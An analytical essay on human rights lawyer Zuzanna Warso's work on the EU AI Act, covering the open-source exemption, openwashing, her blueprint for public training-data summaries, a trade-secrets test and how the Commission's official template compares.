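# Zuzanna Warso on the EU AI Act, open-source AI and data commons

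## Warso's background and her position on open-source AI in the AI Act

Zuzanna Warso is a human rights lawyer in Warsaw and director of research at Open Future, a European think tank on digital openness (the free sharing of software, data and culture). Much of her recent work, often written with colleagues, concerns the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It covers how to decide which open AI models deserve lighter rules, how to write and judge a public summary of the data behind a model, and how to govern shared data sets as a commons, managed collectively under agreed rules.

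Warso came to AI policy from human rights practice. Her official biography, Open Future's *Zuzanna Warso*, lists more than eight years at the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish non-governmental organisation, and a doctorate in international law from the University of Warsaw. At the foundation she worked on SATORI, which the foundation's *HFHR's new project* describes as a sixteen-partner effort to build a common European framework for assessing the ethics of research. She then led a legal study for another EU-funded project, SIENNA. *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for Human Enhancement Technologies* (Warso, Gaskell and colleagues, 2019) drew on reports from twelve countries and found little law that dealt explicitly with human enhancement. It recommended that regulators rethink how they weigh risks and benefits before any new law was written, because the usual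 method misses some ethical and societal effects.

She then worked at Trilateral Research, according to OpenForum Europe's *Zusanna Warso*. There she co-wrote *Analysis of international and EU law and policies* (Santiago, Howkins and colleagues, 2022), which covers climate engineering, neurotechnologies and extended reality. Since 2019 she has also monitored the ethics of research projects for the European Commission as an independent expert. She joined Open Future in June 2022, according to its *Annual report 2022* (2023). In June 2026 Open Future (2026) announced her appointment to the AI Act Advisory Forum, whose 174 members advise the European Commission and the AI Board on implementing the Act.

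### What the Act asks of general-purpose models

The Act treats AI systems and the models inside them separately. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Warso's colleague Paul Keller gives the example of ChatGPT, which is a system, and GPT-4, which is a model. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Earlier drafts of the Act used the term "foundation model".

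An AI system released under a free and open-source licence falls outside the Act unless it is high-risk, is used for a prohibited practice, or does something that triggers disclosure duties, such as conversing with people or generating content.

Article 53(1) sets four duties for models, (a) to (d), and the open-source exemption in Article 53(2) removes two of them. Article 55 adds more duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

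| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Exempt open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Technical documentation, for regulators on request | Yes | No | Yes |
| (b) Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| (c) A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (d) A public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 55: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

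To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers learned in training), and information on its architecture and use, but these conditions do not cover training data.

The documentation under (a) covers where the training data came from and how it was cleaned and filtered. It goes to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and the public never had a right to see it. Under the exemption, regulators therefore lose a file they could have requested, and downstream companies lose the information under (b). Unless the developer of an exempt model volunteers more, what the public learns from the developer depends on (d).

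### Warso on LAION's open letter

Lawmakers had not yet settled any of this when Warso published Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* on 2 May 2023. LAION, a non-profit that releases large open data sets and models, had just warned the European Parliament in a letter that strict rules for every foundation model would make open research in Europe difficult or impossible and leave the continent dependent on a handful of foreign companies. The signatories wanted open models exempted, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed models sold as a service. They also asked for duties in proportion to risk and for public computing facilities.

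Warso agreed with much of this. She wanted the law to protect and encourage open development, invoked the freedom of research in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and described open, publicly supported AI systems as infrastructure for European sovereignty. But she also wanted the rules drafted so that malicious actors could not use an open licence as a loophole. She thought regulation should cover models as well as finished products. Foundation models, she wrote, carry risks that "cannot be fully addressed at the application level", so developers have to deal with them during research and development.

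The argument depends on this last claim, but Warso gave no example of such a risk. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper that Open Future signed that summer with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and LAION, gave a good one. Lensa, an app that turns personal photographs into glamorised portraits, was producing sexualised images of women. The app ran on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model trained on LAION's data set LAION-5B. A reporter searched the data set and found particular images that encouraged the behaviour. A rule on portrait apps would have covered Lensa, but not the data set or other kinds of app that used the same model.

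The case supports Warso's view of where the risk arose. It also supports LAION, since the reporter could trace the fault only because the data were open. The signatories note that proprietary systems show similar biases and that outsiders have far less chance of explaining them.

Warso left the specific safeguards to a dialogue among developers, regulators and the people whom AI systems affect. She asked that it start from what open development already offers, namely wide participation and components that anyone can inspect. That starting point is weaker than it looked in May 2023, because anyone can inspect a model's weights once a developer has posted them, but the weights don't include a list of the data used to train the model.

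### A baseline for every model

Nine days after Warso's post, Keller addressed the missing list in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023). He analysed the text that two parliamentary committees had just adopted, which required disclosure of generative models' use of copyrighted training material. Keller thought this much too narrow. He wanted a general duty of transparency for all training data in all AI systems, though he conceded that personal data would need protection. He would have rejected objections based on trade secrets outright. He compared the duty to food labelling, where the law has long required producers to list their ingredients.

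He also proposed two tiers of duties for foundation models. The coalition paper, which he announced on Open Future's blog on 26 July 2023, developed the idea. All foundation models put into service or placed on the market would meet a baseline of "meaningful transparency, data governance, technical documentation, and risk assessment". Heavier duties would apply only to models in commercial deployment or above some threshold of scale or impact. The signatories explained why volunteers could not meet all the duties. A quality management system requires a defined final product and staff with legal knowledge, and only the owner of the computing cluster can measure energy use. An informal group may also have no one to keep a file for ten years. EleutherAI, for example, worked for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

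The coalition's position is compatible with Warso's post but more definite. She had said that some risks call for safeguards during development. The coalition named a minimum and argued that good open projects meet it anyway, because newcomers cannot contribute to a project without documentation. In a footnote, EleutherAI and the other signatories specified that transparency about data should cover provenance, composition and processing steps.

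However, the same paper asked lawmakers to confirm that posting components in a public repository does not count as placing them on the market. If a model counts as such a component, a group that only uploads one has no baseline duties, and those duties would cover fewer than "all foundation models". Keller had noted this ambiguity in Parliament's text in May, and the coalition paper does not resolve it.

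### Two objections to the exemption

The final compromise of December 2023 adopted the tiers and added the exemption to them. Keller's December analysis, based on a leaked text, called the result a Frankenstein-like combination. The exemption frees open models from documentation that any well-run open project should produce anyway. Open models can therefore be less transparent and less well documented than closed ones, and he argued that this gives companies that dislike disclosure a strong incentive to adopt an open licence while violating its spirit. He proposed limiting the exemption to AI systems and regulating models through the tiers.

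The first half of the objection is right, as the table above shows, but the claim about the incentive is less convincing. In Keller's own analysis, the lifted duties are relatively easy to meet for a model that satisfies the exemption's conditions. A company is unlikely to release its weights, and lose the chance to sell exclusive access, just to avoid those duties. A more modest version of the objection seems more plausible to me, which is that companies that already planned to release their weights may now leave their data undocumented. The data file is the part a company with legal worries would least want to write.

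*Correction: stray characters slipped into the last sentence above. It should begin "A more modest version is more plausible: companies that meant to release their weights anyway…"*

Alek Tarkowski, another colleague of Warso's, objected to the definition itself. In Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024), he pointed out that lawmakers credited freely licensed models with "high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights, architecture and usage information were public, regardless of what developers disclosed about training data. Lawmakers had apparently relied on community norms to get developers to disclose their data. Tarkowski argued that no such norms existed, because the developers of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral had disclosed almost nothing about theirs. Falcon is a doubtful example, since the coalition paper mentions that model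 "and its dataset" among projects that followed EleutherAI's well-documented practice.

Lawmakers acknowledged in recital 104 of the final Act that releasing a model under a free licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data, so they kept the duties on copyright and training-data summaries.

### Openwashing

Openwashing means calling a model open while withholding what openness normally requires. In Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023), Tarkowski used Meta's Llama 2 as a test case. Meta advertised the model as open source, but the licence barred users from improving other language models with Llama 2 or its outputs, and it excluded companies with more than 700 million users. Meta described the training data only vaguely, as a new mix of public material, although it had listed the sources for the first Llama.

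Under the standard of the time, the anti-competitive clauses made the label false, and Tarkowski did not treat the hidden data as disqualifying. He argued that a new standard should require transparency about data, but he doubted Mozilla's proposal to require developers to release it, because they may lawfully train on some material that is not openly licensed.

In April 2025, thirty-one members of the European Parliament raised both points in a letter to the Commission (the Open Source Initiative's copy is titled *Mislabelling of Open Source AI*, 2025). They asked it to rule that models with such restrictions, and whose developers withhold information about code and data, are not open source under the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or imposes restrictions above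 a certain number of users. The guidelines did not make documented training data a condition of the exemption.

### Documentation and release

Warso contributed to the debate over definitions in a session with Tarkowski for the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In their abstract, published in the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2024), they argue that any holistic approach to open-source AI should include data governance, which open-source frameworks had traditionally left out. They treat whether developers should have to share all their training data as a question of feasibility. They were firmer about documentation in their March 2024 white paper, which made documented data a condition of meaningful openness.

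The Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition that October. It requires developers to provide the parameters, the code, and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to release the data itself. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* welcomed the definition.

In the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a member of its Brussels staff, who says he was responsible for creating the Act's open-source exemption, explains why openness should not require the release of training data. The data may contain personal information, and the copyright status of a work can differ between countries. If release were required, one copyrighted image included by accident could make every model trained on the dataset proprietary, with all the duties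 that follow. The Initiative's interview with Felix Reda, *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*, covers the copyright argument at more length.

These are reasons against compulsory release but not against documentation, so they don't undermine Warso and Tarkowski's condition. A hospital, for example, can describe how it collected and filtered patient records without publishing them.

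The separation is less clear in practice. According to the same staff member, describing data to the required standard takes so much work that releasing the data is almost always preferable, and he knew of no compliant system that withheld its data. Documentation also cannot fully replace release. A datasheet for LAION-5B might have warned of sexualised images in general, but the reporter on the Lensa story needed to search the dataset itself.

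A critic in the same discussion had a different worry, that the categories of private data and data obtainable for a fee leave "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance". The Open Source Initiative's own accounts of the requirement also vary. In *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, the Initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, summarises it as releasing the full data set unless that is legally impossible, which is much stricter than requiring only information about the data.

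### Two models under one licence

Suppose two developers release open-weight models, Alder and Birch, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models have the same free licence, and each took 10²⁴ operations to train. Both developers publish the weights, the training code, and information on architecture and use. Both also have a copyright policy and publish the summary that the Act requires.

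Alder's developer adds a full account of the data that lists every source, the collection dates, the filters, and where others can obtain the public portion. One part is a newspaper archive under a contract that forbids redistribution, so the developer describes it and names the owner. Birch's developer adds only that the model learned from "publicly available data".

Both models qualify for the Act's exemption, so neither developer has to give the AI Office technical documentation. If Birch were a closed model, its developer would have to document where the data came from and how it was curated.

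Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, Alder qualifies as open source if its account of its data would let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system, even though its archive is unreleased. Birch does not qualify. Warso's standard leads to the same results because only Alder's data are documented.

If there were no contract, and Alder's developer could lawfully publish the archive but preferred not to, Alder's status under the Act would be the same. Alder would fail the definition as Maffulli summarizes it, but would still pass if only data information were required. It would also still meet Warso and Tarkowski's condition, which is documentation. Their session for the Initiative left open whether sharing should be compulsory.

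Birch's developer has to publish a summary anyway. If the summary named sources and explained how the developer had processed them, Birch would come much closer to Warso's standard without any change to the exemption. Birch would come no closer if a few general phrases were enough to comply.

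## What a public summary of training data should contain

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office. How much Birch's developer has to reveal depends on the words "sufficiently detailed". The European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated to July 2026, still uses the same wording.

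Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, gives some guidance on the level of detail. It helps with interpretation but is not binding on its own. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. A provider could list the main data collections, such as large databases or archives, and describe its other sources in a narrative. It may also expect the AI Office to take "due account" of trade secrets. These instructions are hard to reconcile, because a photographer who wants to enforce her rights needs to know whether particular pictures were used, and a list of the main collections will rarely show that.

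The duty to publish a summary was originally narrower. In *Copyright and AI training data*, the legal scholar Adam Buick (2025) recounts that Parliament's text of June 2023 covered only "training data protected under copyright law". Critics replied that nobody could draw up such a summary, since copyright arises automatically in almost any work and most owners never manage their rights. In the final Act, the summary covers all training content, and a separate duty deals with copyright compliance. The change may have been meant only to solve the critics' practical problem, but it removed the one phrase that tied the summary to copyright. The word "including" in the recital also implies that people other than copyright holders have legitimate interests.

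### Who needs the summary, and for what

In *Sufficiently detailed*, Warso, Gahntz and Keller first ask who has a legitimate interest in training data, and then work out what the summary must contain to be useful to those parties. Warso was the lead author of the brief, which Open Future published in June 2024 with the Mozilla Foundation, where Maximilian Gahntz worked.

Copyright holders need the summary to check whether developers copied their works lawfully. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) if they had lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out. The AI Act treats the training of generative models as text and data mining. To check both conditions, a publisher needs to know which websites and archives the developer copied and how its crawler (the program that collects web pages) handled opt-outs. The publisher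 also needs to know when the pages were copied, since an opt-out from March 2023 may come too late for pages copied in 2022.

People whose personal data ended up in a training set have the right to see it, correct it and have it erased. Some developers had claimed they could not specify what personal data they held. Warso and colleagues answer that the European Data Protection Board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and that researchers have built indexes that let anyone search large training collections for a name or a phone number. They also reject the defence that a model does no harm so long as it never outputs personal data. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with the right to privacy. A data subject would therefore look in the summary for the products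 whose users supplied data, the legal basis for processing, and any steps to anonymise the data. She could not learn from these entries whether her own messages are in the set, but she would know which company to ask.

Researchers want to know what the data contains, its dates and how it was filtered, because without this information they cannot repeat an experiment or trace a model's behaviour to its cause. Warso and her co-authors argue that the right to science obliges states to create conditions in which scientists can scrutinise AI, and they count compulsory disclosure among those conditions. They concede that the right itself does not oblige a private company to share data.

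The summary matters for non-discrimination because companies build many products on one general-purpose model, and a bias in its data can appear in all of them. An equality body would check which languages, regions and groups the data covers and what the developer did to balance them. A public authority that builds on the model could use the same information to decide what to test, and a person who has suffered discrimination could use it to argue that the developer was negligent. The EU Charter's respect for cultural, religious and linguistic diversity also gives speakers of smaller languages an interest in knowing how much of the training data is in their language.

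The brief also covers fair competition. Start-ups want to know where to find good data and which suppliers have already signed exclusive deals, and the three authors suspect that secrecy helps large companies obtain preferential licences. Consumer organisations would use the summary to warn people about likely errors and distortions. Parents and children's rights groups would use it to check whether the developer had removed harmful material before the model was used in a toy or a school program.

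Some of these interests have much stronger legal backing than others. Under the recital, the summary helps people to exercise *rights under Union law*. Copyright holders and data subjects, the two examples on the slides of the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), have rights that they can assert against a developer. A start-up has no general right to learn who supplies its rivals. This difference often does not matter, because one list of data sets and sources serves nearly everybody, but it does matter for entries that only researchers and equality bodies would read, such as sampling methods, because a sceptical regulator can cut those first.

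### The blueprint

The June brief ended with a blueprint for the AI Office's template. After a workshop with experts from industry, academia and civil society, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) published a revised version in September, *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*, which has four parts.

A provider first states how many works, tokens (the fragments into which a developer cuts text) and data sets the training data contains, and the size of the data sets in gigabytes. Developers cut text in different ways, so the provider also explains its method so that readers can compare token counts.

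The second and longest part deals with data sets and their sources. A source is where data came from, such as a newspaper's website. A data set is the processed collection a developer makes from it, for example by crawling the site, removing adverts and duplicates, and storing the articles in one format with those of fifty other papers. One source can contribute to several data sets.

The June version of the blueprint listed sources and data sets separately. If a provider had named a licensed archive and a web crawl as its sources, and listed two data sets called News-1 and News-2, a publisher could not have told which data set held the scraped articles. In the September version, the provider gives the sources of each data set, and of each component if the set is a composite. *Sufficiently detailed summary* (Warso, Keller and Gahntz, 2024) presents this as one of the main changes. It removes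 an easy way to comply while disclosing little.

For each data set, the provider gives a name and link, its share of the total, its owner or curator, its modality (text, image, audio and so on), its languages, and any specific purpose in training. For licensed material, the provider names the source and says whether the licence is exclusive. For users' data it names the products that collected them, and for synthetic data it gives the method of generation. It also gives a date range for each source and, where relevant, explains how it respected opt-outs. If the data include personal data, it states the legal basis for processing them.

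For scraped material, the provider names its crawlers, explains how they chose links, and publishes a weighted list of "the top 5 percent or 100 000 domains" (website addresses) for each modality. Text, images and video have separate lists so that big text sites don't displace photo libraries. The blueprint does not specify whether the higher or lower number applies, and the difference can be large.

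Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, gives figures that help to judge such a list. He reports in the company's *EU Training Data Transparency* that FineWeb, a public data set of web text, draws on 4 million domains. The largest 100 account for 5% of its pages, the largest 1,000 for 13%, and the largest 10,000 for 28%. Five percent of FineWeb's domains would be 200,000, twice the blueprint's other figure. A reader could learn a lot from either list about the kind of text used. But even the longer one would leave out 3.8 million domains, probably including the photographer's small site.

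The third part, on diversity, covers the steps the provider took to make its data representative and, "where feasible", estimates of the proportions of languages, regions and other categories. In the fourth, on processing, the provider describes how it chose what to include and remove, how it anonymised personal data (or why it did not), and how it sampled and labelled data. If it hired crowdworkers to label data, it gives the criteria for recruiting them and the task they received. It also explains how processing may have changed the data. For example, a filter against toxic language may remove some groups' writing more often than others'.

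The September revision mostly tightened the June version. It gave synthetic data a separate entry and made the estimates of diversity conditional on feasibility. It also removed one item, which would have required a provider to say whether anyone had carried out an ethical review of the collection, filtering and further processing of the data, who did it, by what criteria, and with what outcome. The omission is striking because Warso had spent years reviewing the ethics of research. The three did not explain it in their announcement, but the most likely reason is that the item did not fit the recital. A publisher or a data subject could learn something about the developer's conduct from an ethics board's verdict, but not what data the developer used.

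The same reasoning weakens the case for other entries. Warso and her co-authors interpret the recital to mean that a summary should not be "overly technical" but should still contain enough technical detail for every reader with a stake. The recital, however, describes a summary that is comprehensive *instead of* technically detailed. Lawmakers also wrote of listing the "main" collections, whereas the September blueprint covers all of them. The second part of the blueprint fits the legal text fairly well, but that text gives less support for including sampling methods and the effects of processing on "class imbalance" (some categories having far more examples than others), however useful researchers would find them.

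### Usefulness and burden

Jernite, who had advised on the proposal, assessed the June version two weeks after it came out and called it one of the most comprehensive available. He argued that a single form for every kind of data would obscure important details, because a web crawl and a set of answers written by paid workers raise different questions. He also favored domain lists, which take developers little effort to provide and let readers visit the sites and investigate for themselves, so developers need not guess what readers will want to know. He warned that an overcomplicated process would exclude well-meaning developers with few resources.

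His argument is convincing for the domain list, because a developer that has crawled the web can count domains by machine. It is weaker for estimates of demographic proportions in billions of pages, or for an account of what a filter did to them, because those entries require new research. The burden would also fall on small open developers. Developers would at least have to keep records, which would be useful because, according to a *Washington Post* investigation cited by Buick, many AI companies keep no records of their training data for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

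### The trade-secrets test

Developers object mainly to the exposure of trade secrets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include leading AI developers, wrote in a position paper that trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs" because the exact content used in training is very sensitive in a dynamic market.

The case for secrecy is serious. A developer spends money finding out which data work and in what mixture, and a rival who could see the results would avoid that expense. Matthieu Riouf, who runs the image-editing company Photoroom, says in XM's *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* that seeing his competitors' data sets would be "a dream come true". In the AI Office's 2024 consultation, industry respondents also warned of security vulnerabilities. They opposed disclosing individual works and web addresses, specific processing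 steps, and precise percentages, the last two of which the blueprint includes.

The association accepted some disclosure. Under the rival template it launched in January 2025, described in CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025), companies would disclose the types of data, the main sources, and how they selected and used the data. The template's first principle is that transparency may not compromise model safety or the trade secrets of providers *and third parties*. The association also wanted the EU to align with international practice. It and Warso therefore disagree about how detailed the disclosure should be, and about whether disclosure or secrecy should take priority when the two conflict.

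In Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), Warso and Gahntz answered the position paper that December with a two-step test that a provider would have to pass for each category of information. The first step comes from the definition in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), the Trade Secrets Directive. Information is a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Warso and Gahntz accept that developers take such steps, but doubt that much of the information covered by the blueprint meets the other two conditions. Data sets that anyone can download are not secret, and a description of secret data need not be valuable to a rival, who cannot rebuild the data from it. If information passes the first step, the second is to ask whether a public interest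 justifies disclosure anyway. The directive allows this, because under Article 1(2)(b) it does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets for reasons of public interest.

Both steps are less favourable to disclosure than Warso and Gahntz suggest. Under the directive, information can be secret because of the "precise configuration and assembly of its components", even when people in the trade know every component. A list of well-known public data sets, with the percentage of each, might therefore qualify. On the second step, Article 1(2)(b) allows other laws to compel disclosure but does not settle how much. Warso and Gahntz also quote recital 21 of the directive, on not undermining fundamental rights or the public interest, but that passage concerns the remedies that courts grant to owners of secrets. The public interest has to be weighed against trade secrets under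 the AI Act itself, in which lawmakers required a summary and also asked for "due account" to be taken of trade secrets. This shows that trade secrets need not be protected "at all costs", but not that the public interest always prevails.

The test is easier to judge on cases. Suppose the developer of a third model, Cedar, claims secrecy for three entries.

The first is a public data set, a collection of government notices that anyone can download, which makes up 6% of Cedar's training data. The collection is not secret, and its name alone would be of little use to a rival, so the summary should include it. Whether to include the 6% figure is less clear, because a full set of such figures would reveal the data mixture. If the figure counts as a secret, the second step favours giving a range of 5 to 10% instead. That would be precise enough for an equality body or a researcher, who needs to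 know only roughly how much the collection mattered.

Cedar's developer also has an exclusive licence to a Lisbon publisher's archive. If the two companies have announced the deal, the claim fails at the first step. If they have kept it confidential, the claim probably passes that step, since a rival would like to know which archives are already taken, and the publisher may have a secret of its own. But the authors in the archive have a strong interest in learning that their publisher has licensed their books, and start-ups have some interest in knowing that the licence is exclusive. Recital 107 also mentions large private databases among the things to list. The summary should include the publisher's name and the fact that the licence is exclusive, but it can leave out the price, because none of these readers needs it.

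The third entry is a filter that scores every web page for its similarity to a set of encyclopaedia articles and drops any page that scores below 0.31. The software may be public, in which case its name is not a secret. The choice of articles and the threshold cost money to find, and they easily pass the first step. An association of Sicilian speakers that wants to know whether the model will serve them needs to learn that the filter favours encyclopaedic prose and how much Sicilian text it removed, but it doesn't need the exact threshold. The blueprint mentions the "metrics or cosine similarities" (measures of how alike two texts are) behind a cut-off as examples of what a provider should describe. Taken literally, that would mean disclosing more than the test supports.

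### What disclosure can do for copyright holders

Even a detailed summary would do little to settle the dispute over copyright. Buick considers transparency necessary but insufficient, because it only helps people enforce existing law, which he finds inadequate. When he wrote, the EU's opt-out had no generally recognised technical standard, so copyright owners could not reliably reserve their rights. Copyright is also territorial, so if a developer does all its copying in a country that permits it, there may be no infringement for the summary to reveal. When an owner does have a claim, negotiating over one work among millions will usually cost more than the work is worth to the developer. Buick expects AI companies to sign licences with large publishers instead, with little of the money reaching individual authors.

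Buick also doubts that a summary can show whether a developer respected a particular opt-out, because he reads the recital as ruling out identifying individual works. The FineWeb figures support this doubt for small sites. The AI Office also won't check individual works, since under recital 108 it monitors whether providers have met their duties without assessing the training data work by work. These limits weaken the hope in the brief that creators could use the summary to find out whether a model was trained on their works. They weaken the rest of Warso's case much less, because a data subject or a researcher can act on information about a whole data set, and Buick accepts the arguments from bias and public trust.

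Others want a longer list. CSPLA (2024), a council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright, concluded that the Act does not rule out a list of the protected works used in training. This reading has some merit, because a list of titles is long without being technical, but it fits poorly with the recital's phrase "main data collections". The European Parliament's legal affairs committee goes further in its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). It calls for an itemised list of every protected work and rejects the trade-secrets objection, arguing that mere information about other people's content is not a trade secret. If a provider were not fully transparent, courts would presume that it had used the work in question unless it proved otherwise. Parliament adopted the resolution in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, according to the European Parliament's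 *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission. CCIA's European office told Brussels Signal (2026) that the EU should enforce the rules it already has.

The presumption would help the photographer more than any list of domains, because she would no longer have to prove something only the developer can know. She would still need a right that the developer had infringed, and her claim would have to be worth more than it cost to bring.

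## How the official template and the first summaries compare with Warso's proposal

The AI Office presented a first outline of its template on 17 January 2025, four months after Warso, Gahntz and Keller revised their blueprint. It presented the outline to a working group on copyright for the Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can choose to sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Participants had two weeks to comment.

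The European AI Office promised on its slides to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Keller had compared training data to food ingredients to argue for a full list, but the AI Office used the same comparison to justify a partial one. Developers would report how much text, image, audio and video data they had used. They would name a public data set only if it made up more than 5% of all their public data, and would list the top 10% of scraped domains separately for each modality.

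### The January feedback

Warso and Gahntz replied on 29 January in Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025). They wanted a list of every data set and had two objections to the 5% threshold.

Developers could avoid the 5% threshold by splitting a large data set. Suppose Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, makes up 60% of a developer's public data. If the developer divided it by language into fifteen parts of 4% each, it wouldn't have to name any of them, and without a full list nobody outside the company could tell. The threshold also treated text and video unequally, because text takes up far less space. A large library of books could fall below 5% because the developer had also used some video. If the AI Office insisted on a threshold, Warso and Gahntz wanted it set much lower.

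They also asked for a date range for each source and for information on anonymisation. The outline required developers to explain how they removed "unwanted" content but let them decide what counted as unwanted. Warso and Gahntz thought this gave developers too much discretion.

This feedback is the only documented involvement of Warso or Open Future in the Code of Practice process. The AI Office had invited comments from the working group, but Warso and Gahntz did not claim to have drafted any of the Code. Their comments were on the template, which is a separate document. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template is mandatory and is the only guidance for the summaries, while the voluntary Code covers other duties, such as the copyright policy.

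### The official template and the blueprint

The European Commission published the official template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. It largely met both objections to the threshold by lowering the figure to 3%, applying it to each modality separately, and telling providers not to split data sets to get under it. The Commission had received comments from 111 stakeholders, so these changes can't be credited to Warso and Gahntz alone.

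The rule against splitting may still have a gap. The template lists "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of public data sets, so a developer that used forty snapshots of equal size could argue that each was a separate data set with a share of at most 2.5%.

Warso did not mention the new threshold in her response of 30 July, *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (Open Future, 2025). She saw the influence of her work with Mozilla in the categories of data source, the coverage of every stage of training, and the range of legitimate interests. The last is easy to confirm, because the January slides gave only copyright holders and data subjects as examples, whereas the July notice also covers consumers, non-discrimination, research and competition.

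Her complaint was that the Commission had accepted these interests and then watered down the information meant to serve them.

| Item | Blueprint | Official template |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | Works, tokens, number of data sets, gigabytes | One of three broad ranges for each modality |
| Public data sets | All of them, with each one's share of the total | Names and links for those above 3%; a general description of the rest |
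| Licensed data | Source, licence, and whether it is exclusive | Whether there is any, and its modality |
| Other private data | Source and licence | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data | Weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality | Top 10% of domains, without weights |
| Synthetic data | Method of generation | Models that generated it |
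| Processing | Filtering, anonymisation, sampling, labelling | Respect for copyright opt-outs; removal of illegal content |

The size ranges reveal very little. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have 10,000 times as much text as another. The Commission says it used ranges to avoid exposing the exact mix of a developer's data. An exact total would reveal much less about the mix than percentages would, although a rival could still learn from it how much data the developer needed to reach a given level of performance.

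For licensed data, a developer ticks a box and names the modality. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the contracts because they are parties to them. A publisher would know, but the authors in its archive may not. Of the Commission's departures from the blueprint, this is the hardest to reconcile with the Act, because Recital 107 gives "large private or public databases" as examples of what a summary could list.

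Warso's criticism of the processing section has less support in the law. She warned that a company could technically comply by writing that it had used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". Researchers would then be unable to find out whether a developer had filtered its data for gender balance, and individuals would be unable to check whether it had anonymised their posts. The Commission answers that it required specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law, which is close to the wording of the recital. It also changed the wording from "unwanted" content to "illegal" content, so companies no longer define the term themselves but have less to explain.

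The official template is stricter than the blueprint in two places. It requires developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data, which would show whether they had trained on a competitor's outputs. Its domain list can also be longer. For a crawl as broad as FineWeb, which covers 4 million domains, the top 10% would be 400,000 domains, twice the larger of the blueprint's two figures.

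Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The limit of 1,000 applies to any crawl of more than 20,000 domains, so a company using a crawl the size of FineWeb would list only 0.025% of its domains. In January the AI Office planned to exclude small companies whose models posed systemic risk from this reduced requirement, but the July template contains no such exception.

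For sites that aren't on the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. This would help the photographer with a small website more than either version of the list, but it is voluntary.

Under the official template, the developer of Cedar, the model with three contested entries, would have to name the collection of government notices but not its 6% share. The Lisbon publisher's archive would appear only as a tick beside "text". The encyclopaedia filter would not appear, because the template leaves out measures that select data to make a model more capable. The association of Sicilian speakers would have to rely on a general description of the languages covered. Providers are supposed to focus that description on the EU's official languages, which do not include Sicilian.

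Warso attributed the weakening to industry lobbying and a wider preference in Brussels for simplification. She did not trace any particular change to a lobbyist, and the recital accounts for much of the difference between the template and her blueprint. But the recital was the same in January, when the AI Office still intended to require actual sizes and a domain list for each modality, so it cannot explain why the office dropped those requirements. Pressure from developers is a reasonable guess.

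### Which domains the list leaves out

Warso's most specific objection concerned the change to the domain list. In the July template, providers rank domains by how much they took from each and list the top 10%, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". A provider could take this to mean separate lists for text, images and video, or one combined list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported the same uncertainty a week after Warso's post.

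Suppose a developer has scraped 1,000 text domains of 1 GB each and 100 video domains of 50 GB each. If the developer ranks all 1,100 domains by size and lists the top 10%, the 110 domains listed will include all 100 video domains but only 10 text domains.

If each text domain supplied 10,000 pages and each video domain 100 videos, and the developer ranked by the number of items instead, the text domains would take all 110 places.

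| Method | Text domains listed | Video domains listed |
|---|---|---|
| One list, ranked by gigabytes | 10 | 100 |
| One list, ranked by number of items | 110 | 0 |
| Separate lists | 100 | 10 |

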